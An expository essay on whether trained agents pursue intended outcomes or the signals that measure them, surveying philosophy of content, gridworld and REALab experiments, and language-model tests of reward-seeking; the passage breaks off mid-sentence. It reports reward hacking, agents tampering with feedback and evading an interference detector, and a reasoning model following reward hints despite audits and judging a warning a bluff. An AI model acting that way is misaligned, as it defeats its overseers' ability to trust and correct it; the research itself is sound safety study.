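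The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to suggest that "gavagai" means the whole rabbit. But the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" would also be correct if "gavagai" means a rabbit part.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully determines a scientific theory either, yet we still accept that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translations remain possible even after we have settled on a complete physical theory of the world. He held that the physical facts fix all the facts there are, so if they do not fix which translation is correct, there is no fact about which one is. By the same test, a robot's goal is indeterminate if all the physical facts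 about the robot together leave it open.

Quine's argument does not show that the greenhouse robot fails this test, because the robot's case differs from his in two ways. Quine allowed only facts about a speaker's observable behaviour, but an engineer can also inspect every weight in a network. In his example, observation cannot separate a rabbit from its parts because every scene that contains a rabbit also contains a rabbit part, whereas a damp cloth on the robot's moisture sensor can produce a wet reading while the plants stay dry.

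*Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. The same may be true of goals. If the watering robot's weights on the water and the reading add up to 1, its weight on the reading must be below 0.8. If nothing else about the robot narrows this range, it has no exact weights, but it is still a fact that its weight on the water is above 0.2.

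Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein (1982) presents a sceptic who allows facts of any kind, including facts about the mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, we are to imagine somebody who has only ever added small numbers and is now asked for 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

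Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus, and if the rule was quus, the correct answer is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes addition the rule they were following, without questioning anybody's memory or arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the argument extends to anything with mental or linguistic content. The masked reward functions of the identifiability theorems have the same form as quus, since they match the original reward function on everything that happens in training and differ elsewhere.

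One reply is that the person was *disposed* to answer 125. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anybody to take in, while addition applies to all numbers. This matters little in the greenhouse, where one damp cloth is enough to separate the two goals. A more serious objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The teaching handout *rule following* points out that if dispositions fix the rule, nobody can ever break it. Kripke's sceptic wants a fact that determines which answers are correct, as well as which answers the person will give. An account of a robot's goal should likewise allow for the robot failing to achieve it.

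In Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction, from the 1950s, an object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. Calling "grue" more complicated doesn't settle which prediction to accept, because in a language where "grue" and its opposite "bleen" are basic words, the definition of "green" mentions a date. The same difficulty arose in comparing the lengths of the two goals' descriptions.

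Goodman's emeralds are a case of underdetermination, since the next one will be green or blue whatever we predict. A greenhouse robot with a grue-like goal would value the water until the panel comes off and the reading from then on. If a robot picks up the cloth on the day the panel comes off, its behaviour does not show whether its goal has just changed or it had this composite goal all along.

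### The frog and the fly

A frog feeds itself by snapping at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the visual state that triggers the snap represents. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether it means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his reasoning, which assumes for simplicity that the flies and the small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were always the same objects. Snapping at one was then exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The distinction matters because a frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake only if the state means "fly".

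The frog puzzle is the closest of these to the greenhouse case because it involves a real selection process. Like training, natural selection strengthened whatever worked while a valuable thing and its visible sign occurred together. The fly corresponds to the water, the small dark shape to the wet reading, and the speck of dirt to the damp cloth. The match is imperfect because the frog puzzle is about what a state represents, while the greenhouse case is about what the robot pursues.

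Fodor's example is a case of a wider problem, called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it. If crumpled paper blowing down the street makes somebody think of a cat, then "cat" represents cats or crumpled paper, and the thought was not a mistake. A theory that defined a robot's goal as whatever the robot brings about would have the same fault. The goal would be "watered plants or a damp cloth on the sensor", and the robot could never fail to achieve it.

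The usual reply to Fodor is that selection is a causal process. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. This reply rules out properties that merely accompany the useful one, but it does not settle the frog's case. The frog got its food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so its targets' being food and their being small, dark and moving both contributed to its survival.

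Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He used certain ocean bacteria to illustrate how hard it can be to identify that function. Their internal magnets pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, but a bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. Whether the bacteria have made an error depends on whether the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen or magnetic north. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the thing itself only if it can learn any number of new signs of it, because its state can then come to respond to signs outside any fixed list. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. By Dretske's standard, a robot that keeps learning new ways to detect water is a better candidate for representing water than one with a single sensor, but its list of signs also becomes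 fixed when it stops learning.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped past frogs only when there was food in front of them, so on her account the state represents frog food. Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see red things. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence.

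Karen Neander's account gives the opposite answer for the frog. She holds that a system represents what selection shaped it to respond to. The frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to nutritional value, so the brain state represents something small, dark and moving. She adds a rule so that the state does not represent the light reaching the frog's eye. The visual system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round, so it represents the object.

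*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that the frog's state has no determinate content and do not consider this a problem. Papineau restricts the claim to creatures without separate beliefs and desires, so it may not apply to a system that can represent the plants and the sensor separately and reason about how they differ.

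### Four accounts of a trained policy's goal

Theories of what a goal is give different answers for the three robots.

| Account of the goal | Watering robot | Cloth robot | Mixed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional: what it would do in separating cases | the water | the reading | no single goal |
| Representational: what it encodes and uses to choose | depends on its internal workings | depends on its internal workings | depends on its internal workings, and may be nothing |
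| Historical: what training selected it for | the same as for the others | the same as for the others | the same as for the others |
| Interpretive: the description that best predicts it | the water, if predictions include days without the panel | the reading, on the same condition | a more complicated goal, or a list of habits |

On the dispositional account, there is a fact about the watering robot's goal even if the panel never comes off. The main objection follows from the earlier division of behaviour into a planner and a reward. A robot whose goal is for the plants to have water may still reach for the cloth if it mistakes the sensor for the soil. To count only the choices it makes without mistakes, we would already need to know its goal, because a mistake is a failure to serve one's own goal.

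Removing the panel may also change the goal. If the robot is still learning, a few days of earning 0.9 with the cloth could give it a new goal. This is easier to check in software than in an animal, because the grower can restore the robot's original weights and memory before every trial. The restored robot would still repeat any mistake, though. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a measure that could help with mistakes. It first tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. If the robot can tell sensors from soil in other tasks, confusion becomes a less likely reason for using the cloth.

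The representational account handles mistakes better. A robot may encode "the plants have water" as its target and wrongly believe that the cloth will achieve it. Researchers could test this by altering the encoded quantity and checking whether the robot's choices change. But they would first have to work out what the quantity represents, which raises the same problem as the frog example. If a group of artificial neurons was active on every watered day in training, it could equally well stand for the water or the reading. Showing the network a day when the cloth is used would help, but the answer would then depend partly on how the neurons are disposed to respond.

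A network may also contain no such quantity. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that the outputs of AI systems do not generally reflect stable internal states that act as beliefs, and treats the matter as largely empirical. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical of the tools for investigating it. They discuss a study in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's activations, using networks trained with sparse and dense loss functions as examples. Such a classifier relies on the assumption that sparse losses produce goal-directed networks, and it doesn't distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one.

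The historical account also allows for failure, since a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. If rewards in the greenhouse depended on the sensor, watering earned reward by producing a wet reading, so both the water and the reading contributed to the reward. Neander's rule about means would favour the reading, because the robot supplied water as a means to a wet reading and not the reverse. But the reading was also a means to reward, so the rule seems to lead to the last step in the causal chain, as Cohen's experiments did.

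A more basic objection is that a robot's history may not match what it does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a trained agent may not internalise its reward function as its goal. The watering robot and the cloth robot could have been trained with identical rewards and different random seeds. On the historical account, they would then have the same goal, and at least one of them would be defective.

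Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, but on a historical account his words and thoughts are about nothing, because he has no past. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the cloth robot's weights, the robot would have no goal on this account, but it would still reach for the cloth every morning. Defenders of the account reply that intuitions about freak cases cannot refute a theory of what meaning is, just as a liquid that looks like water cannot refute the claim that water is H₂O. That reply may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help a grower who wants to know what these weights will make the robot do.

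The interpretive account comes from Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* adopts this approach because it allows precise descriptions of AI systems without taking a position on whether they really have minds. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many ascriptions may lead to identical predictions in the situations of interest, and that there may be no ground truth about which is correct. We can usually assume that an animal's goal is food, safety, fighting or mating and infer its beliefs from that, but with language models we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

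On the interpretive account, if we consider only days with the panel on, there is no fact about whether the cloth robot wants water or a wet reading. Yet this robot will leave the plants dry when the panel comes off, and it already has the weights that will make it do so. If we consider every possible situation, the two goals no longer fit equally well, but the account then differs little from the dispositional one and has the same problem with mistakes.

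### Measuring goal-directedness

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to let them measure both in an AI system. The most developed attempt for goals is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It turns Dennett's idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

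The calculation starts from a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. With a single decision, these are the softmax policies π_β described earlier, one for each value of β. If π is the system's actual policy and n the number of available actions, then

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)].

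In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting softmax policy matches this probability and gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

The same formula gives these scores for the greenhouse, with the usual costs of each action included.

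| Behaviour | MEG for the outcome goal | MEG for the signal goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always waters, panel on | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always waters, cloth within reach | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Always uses the cloth | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With the panel on, the two goals have equal scores because their values are equal. Once the cloth is within reach, the watering robot's scores for the two goals differ clearly. The last row looks odd because MEG allows β to be negative, so a system that reliably does the worst thing under a utility function scores as highly as one that does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. Under that variant, the cloth robot scores −1.10 for the outcome goal and 1.10 for the signal goal.

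If we do not know a system's utility function, we can choose target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target T only through some variables S, its score for S is at least as high as its score for T. With the panel on, the robot affects the reading only through the water, so, leaving costs aside, a robot that pursues only the reading scores at least as highly for water as for the reading. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate aims *pseudo-terminal goals*, because they look like ends in themselves when judged by behaviour alone.

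Their experiments also show that the best predictive description can differ from the goal behind a policy. In a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time. As the goal became easier, the policy's score for its true reward fell, because many other policies would have done well too. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher than that. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that covered only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

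The score also depends on which variables are chosen. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Conversely, a robot's score may be misleadingly low if nobody includes the variable it pursues.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is about granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. They add that when several agents respond to each other's choices, the calculations quickly become too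 large to carry out.

The granularity argument is weaker when the extra condition affects a choice. As in the earlier example, a robot whose goal is "the plants have water" would act differently from one whose goal is "the plants have water and the sensor reads wet" if the sensor jammed on "dry". If an added condition would never change any choice, there may well be no fact about whether the goal includes it. A score that depends on the chosen variables is not therefore arbitrary, since anyone who uses the same variables and actions for the greenhouse will get the numbers in the table.

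MEG's more serious limit here is that it measures behaviour only on the observed distribution. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment might distinguish true goals, which would still predict behaviour, from spurious ones, which predicted it only because they were correlated with the true goals. They leave this to future work.

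## Reinforcement learning environments that separate outcome from signal

Simulated worlds are a natural place to look for evidence on which goal training selects, because the experimenter controls both the outcome and the instrument that reports on it. A clean test has to meet four conditions:

1. Outcome and signal agree in every situation that occurs in training.
2. They come apart only at test, after learning has stopped, so that the test cannot change the goal.
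3. The agent can tell that they have come apart, and it can bring about either one.
4. Control cases rule out chance, habit and incompetence.

### A clean test in the greenhouse

The damp cloth works poorly for this test. A robot trained with the panel on has never put a cloth on the sensor, so it may ignore the cloth either because its goal is for the plants to have water or because it hasn't learned what a cloth does to the reading. Testing the robot on days that require no new skill works better.

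Suppose the robot can see both the soil and the sensor reading, and can either water, with the usual penalty of 0.2, or do nothing. In training, the soil and the sensor are either both dry or, after rain, both wet. In testing, the grower adds two kinds of day. On the first, a leak has wet the sensor but the soil is dry. On the second, rain has watered the plants but a ledge has kept the sensor dry, though watering would wet it.

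| Robot | Both dry | Both wet | Leak: dry soil, wet reading | Ledge: wet soil, dry reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | waters | idles | waters | idles |
| Signal goal | waters | idles | idles | waters |
| Equal blend of the two | waters | idles | waters | waters |
| Waters out of habit | waters | waters | waters | waters |
| Freezes on unfamiliar days | waters | idles | idles | idles |
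| Acts at random | waters half the time | waters half the time | waters half the time | waters half the time |

Each of the two goals requires the robot to water on one test day and hold back on the other, so a robot that acts out of habit or freezes will not match either goal. The blend waters on both days as long as each of its weights is above 0.2. Freezing is harder to interpret, because a robot whose goal is satisfied by either water or a wet reading would also hold back on both days.

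A robot that acts at random has a 1 in 4 chance of showing the outcome pattern on one pair of test days, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing it on five pairs in a row. Repeating the test days gives more evidence about that robot, but not about what training usually produces. Finding that out requires training many robots from different random seeds. If two robots out of two have the signal goal, the share of all such robots that have it could still be as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If twenty out of twenty have it, the lower limit is 86 per cent.

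The grower should also decide beforehand what counts as failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of a misgeneralised goal requires behaviour that looks goal-directed and earns low true reward, but sets no threshold for how low that reward must be.

### Tomatoes and a bucket

The best-known environment that separates outcome from signal is the tomato garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of grid worlds no larger than ten cells by ten. The agent moves one cell at a time and waters a tomato plant by walking onto it. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out.

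The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. A separate *performance function*, which the agent never observes, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. One cell contains a bucket. When the agent enters that cell, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered, but the plants keep drying out.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward by using the bucket but did badly on the hidden score. If "worst" meant lowest reward, the discarded runs may include agents that never found the bucket, so we can't tell from the results how often training produces agents that use it.

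The garden fails the first condition because the bucket is available from the first step of training. In a later text version of the garden, the highest possible reward for a 50-step episode is roughly 55, and the highest hidden score is roughly 15. Reward and hidden score are equal for an agent that stays out of the bucket, so an agent that uses the bucket can get more than three times the reward it could get by watering alone. The rewards therefore contradict the outcome goal, as sensor-based rewards do in the greenhouse once the panel is off.

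The third condition is doubtful too. While the agent stands in the bucket cell, it can't see which tomatoes are dry, and the networks had little or no memory of earlier steps. Leike and colleagues raise a related objection, that the agent can't know the bucket isn't a sprinkler that waters everything at once. They kept the environment because they want agents that interpret their designers charitably, even when the reward is wrong.

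In another environment in the set, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30 if a supervisor is present and none otherwise. The supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The hidden score subtracts 30 for crossing the tile in either case. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent, but the unsupervised training episodes had rewarded them for doing so. A version without this problem would keep the supervisor present throughout training and remove it only at test.

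One of the worlds has a separate test layout. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is moved by one cell at test. Reaching the goal earns 50, but the average return on the test layout was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Reward and hidden score are identical in this world, so only incompetence can explain the failure. The set therefore contains one world where the signal can mislead and another where the test situation is new, but none with both.

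### The gridworlds in text form

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models without any training on them. The prompts showed the grid and listed the possible actions but did not mention a goal or a reward. Each model played 100 episodes.

| Model in the tomato garden | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
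| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The identical figures in the last row suggest that Qwen3-235B-Instruct stayed out of the bucket. This is weak evidence of an outcome goal, because the model reached only about a third of the possible hidden score. The other three rows are no stronger as evidence of a signal goal, because a model that doesn't know its task may walk into an unexplained cell just to find out what is there.

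In another of these worlds, one tile may switch the agent off, and a safe agent doesn't try to disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score there, but the score was misleading because, in its reasoning, the model mistook the tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the object up.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the worlds, excluding the tomato garden. Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between reward and hidden score. After training in the supervisor world, a model with 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration, since the models settled on the short path before trying the safe one. But the short path earns more in unsupervised episodes,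 so a model that explored perfectly would still have learned to take it.

### Feedback made of movable blocks

In the tomato garden, the programmers wrote the bucket's effect into the rules by hand. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed *REALab* so that interference would arise from the ordinary physics of a simulated world. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch, but REALab stores each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads there.

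The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Each new reward moves the second block to a position measured from where the first block originally stood, but each reading uses the first block's current position. Moving the second block therefore makes one reading wrong, and moving the first makes every later reading wrong.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can open a door by standing on a sensor and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The task is easy to score because the simulator tracks how many apples the agent has collected, the value the simulator wrote to the blocks and the value the agent read.

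Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring the false readings and the true return together, because an agent with a low return may have learned to move the blocks or may never have learned to find its way around. They admit they have no principled way to distinguish active interference from a failure to keep the blocks in working order, so they compare each agent with a baseline.

### Decoupled approval

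*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in REALab. The method builds on the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues had proposed, in which an agent can learn about a state without being in it. Here, a supervisor grades actions instead of states. Each grade already reflects the action's long-term effects, so the agent chooses the action with the highest expected grade and doesn't plan ahead.

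At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The grade for k then determines the update. Suppose that the supervisor's true grade is δ(k), and that the state produced by a adds an error c to whatever grade arrives. In a policy-gradient method, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

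The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 however the policy changes. On average, the error therefore has no effect on what the agent learns.

Suppose the true grades in the greenhouse are 0.8 for watering and −0.1 for using the cloth, and that using the cloth adds 1 to the next grade. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, the cloth gets 0.9 and beats watering, which gets 0.8. If the robot instead asks about an independently drawn action, and uses the cloth on half of all days, both grades rise by 0.5 on average, so watering gets 1.3 and the cloth 0.4.

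The proof requires the error to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action could raise grades only when the agent asks about that same action. For example, a persuasive assistant might convince its user that persuasion is helpful.

The experiment compared several agents on the apple task and counted an episode as interference if the reading was ever off by more than 10. The grades came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards.

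| Agent | Episodes with interference | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected interference | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

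*Q-learning* estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is the rate of accidental moves. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with short-sighted approval. Agents trained on ordinary approval moved the blocks only when their route to the apples passed close by, which fits Cohen's view that short-sighted agents are safer.

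The penalty in the second row relied on a detector, a network trained to recognise interference. The detector also ended the episode when its confidence exceeded 50 per cent. It stopped 98 per cent of episodes for an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, and interfered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

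The percentages are averages over 5,000 episodes but only two training runs. The two runs differed by less than 3 percentage points for most agents, but by 20 points for the agent that read its rewards from the blocks. The averages are therefore precise for these particular networks but much less precise for the training method in general.

Uesato and colleagues also ran a much smaller task 100 times for each method. The agent chose between an action with a true grade of 1 and an action with a true grade of 0 that added 10 to the grades. Decoupled Q-learning preferred the first action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 of its runs, while ordinary approval did so in none.

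A version of decoupled Q-learning without one correction succeeded in only 15 runs with the same feedback. When its policy shifted towards the corrupting action, the agent both took that action and asked about it more often, so it tended to ask about the action when grades were inflated. The missing correction gives less weight to answers about actions the agent asks about often. The feedback alone is therefore not enough to predict what an algorithm will learn to pursue.

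### When interference pays during training

In all these experiments, the agents could interfere while they were learning, and interference earned more of the feedback that trained them. An agent that learned to move the blocks had learned what its rewards favoured. Any successful learner would have done so, including one that would have acquired the outcome goal if the blocks had been bolted to the floor. The good results have the same limitation. Agents trained with decoupled approval gathered apples because, on average, the feedback favoured apples.

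This doesn't count against the experiments, which Uesato and colleagues designed to find out which algorithms give agents a reason to interfere. At the end of their paper, they raise the separate question of which goal an agent acquires when both fit the feedback. They ask whether agents could still be inclined to interfere if good safeguards had prevented all interference in training, and leave the answer to future work. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that false feedback may closely match true feedback in training and diverge from it in use.

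REALab came close to such a test by accident. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents never discovered that they could move the blocks, so the readings stayed accurate throughout training. Kumar and colleagues treated this as a nuisance and moved the blocks closer. Even placing one of those agents beside a block would not have shown which goal it had, because an agent that has never moved a block doesn't know how moving one affects its reward.

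### Newer environments

Recent work has added environments in which the reward differs from what the designer intended, but in most of them the difference is already present while the agent is learning. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds and adds text scenarios with the same hazards, such as a database migration. The agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) evaluates five reinforcement learning algorithms and defines the true objective separately from the proxy reward used in training. In one example, the proxy is the share of users who click and the true objective is the share who buy. These can diverge in the training data as easily as afterwards.

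In the coin experiment and the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the competing goals lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior at test, but both goals are about things in the world rather than a measurement. Among environments for agents trained from scratch, ones that separate an outcome from its measurement only at test seem to be very rare, and there may not be any yet.

An environment that separates outcome from signal should not be difficult to build. The tomato garden would need a lamp beside each plant, a reward for lit lamps, and no bucket. In training, walking onto a plant would water it, and each lamp would be lit exactly when its tomato was watered. At test, the experimenter could freeze the network and place the agent halfway between a dry tomato with a lit lamp and a watered tomato with an unlit one. An agent whose goal is watered tomatoes would go to the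 dry tomato, while one whose goal is lit lamps would go to the unlit lamp. Swapping the sides would rule out a preference for left or right, and varying the lamps' size would test whether the cue that is easier to see becomes the goal.

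## Tests that separate the two in language models

The two goals can lead a language model to behave differently if it believes that its grader rewards something other than what its users or developers want, even if that belief is false. In the greenhouse example, a robot with the signal goal pulled at a firmly fixed panel because it expected to gain from wetting the sensor behind it. Researchers can create such a case by changing what a model believes about its grader. A model that pursues the grader's approval should then change its behaviour, while a model that pursues the intended outcome should change only if it takes the grader's preferences as evidence about that outcome.

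### Data sets in which measurement and truth differ

The earlier *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) instead built disagreement between outcomes and measurements into the data. It introduced four data sets of texts, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. In one, the outcome is that a Python function works as intended, and the measurements are software tests. Some functions pass only because they contain the expected answers to those tests. Another data set resembles the vault example, with sensors that report on a diamond.

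A language model first learns to predict the measurements. A detector must then identify which cases are genuine among those where every measurement is favourable. It can learn from a trusted set of simpler cases without tampering. The detection methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the data sets, but left plenty of room for improvement.

Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, which separates what a model answers from what it represents. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. The best probing method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between prompts that the model answers truthfully and prompts that it does not, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

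Both projects test whether a detector can find the truth when the model's output or the measurement is wrong. They don't test which goal training selects. Mallen and colleagues trained the quirky models to make their errors, and the tampering in the other data sets is part of the texts, not something the model chose to do.

A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), found that detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Developers have also begun to look for representations of graders in their own models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

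### A hint in the prompt

The simplest way to tell a model about its grader is to put the information in the prompt. The 2026 post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a minimal test of this kind. The user asks for an even number, but the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model gives an odd number.

The test grew out of observations of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that mentioned more and more often during reinforcement learning that it might be in an alignment test. It often identified a test correctly, kept reasoning, and then chose the misaligned action anyway, which did not fit the researchers' initial explanation that it was trying to determine whether the scenario was real. In almost every environment, o3 seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward, so the researchers built a task that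 does not raise the question of whether the scenario is real.

They compared the released o3 with an early and a late checkpoint (copies of the model saved during training) from a stage of training that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two models.

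Several variants test simpler explanations:

- The model might follow any conspicuous hint. But it did not do so when the field had a negative name such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it increasingly exploited fields called "score" or "grade".
- The model might not understand what the user wants. But the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after increasingly emphatic statements that this would be misaligned and unwanted.
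- The model might follow the hint only because doing so is easy. But the late checkpoint also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, and then followed it.
- The model might expect nobody to notice. A stated audit rate had some effect, but the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. When the prompt warned that people would read its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

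The bluff shows why the researchers are cautious about these results. Putting a statement in the prompt does not guarantee that the model believes it. The late checkpoint went through nearly every plausible interpretation, often repeatedly, so the researchers say the test measures a bias towards some interpretations and how that bias changes during training.

The lower rate in the released model is also ambiguous. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers argued that safety training had partly taught o3 to recognise tests, and expected this to explain many of its correct answers here. They had not yet run the experiment to check this. Another commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such obvious misbehaviour, so the results suggest a model whose goal is reward in the current episode. The researcher replied that training had not penalised the model for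 looking misaligned, and that the model might reasonably expect no serious retraining if caught.

Højmark and colleagues had similar trouble with a larger prompt-based test, in which they told the model that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. Early and late o3 checkpoints both tended to follow the grader's preference, but the late one did not do so more overall. Five other prompt-based tests were no clearer. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

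Their results for GPT-5.5, a later model that had undergone safety training, show that a small change to the prompt can reverse such measurements. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. Adding a one-line prefix that encouraged the model to think about the test changed these figures to −5 and −9. In some transcripts, the model treated the stated preference as a trap.

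### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a method that keeps the grader's preference out of the prompt. It uses *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. Afterwards, the model tends to act as though it believes the claim.

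Giving a model one belief about what its grader prefers is not enough to show whether it seeks the grader's approval. Suppose a model learns from training documents that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to for-loops, and then starts writing comprehensions. It may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the documents may just have made comprehensions more salient.

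The inference about other people's wishes occurred in practice. In an early trial, the researchers took a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European law in favour of comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. The final method therefore always pairs the grader with another authority that has the opposite preference:

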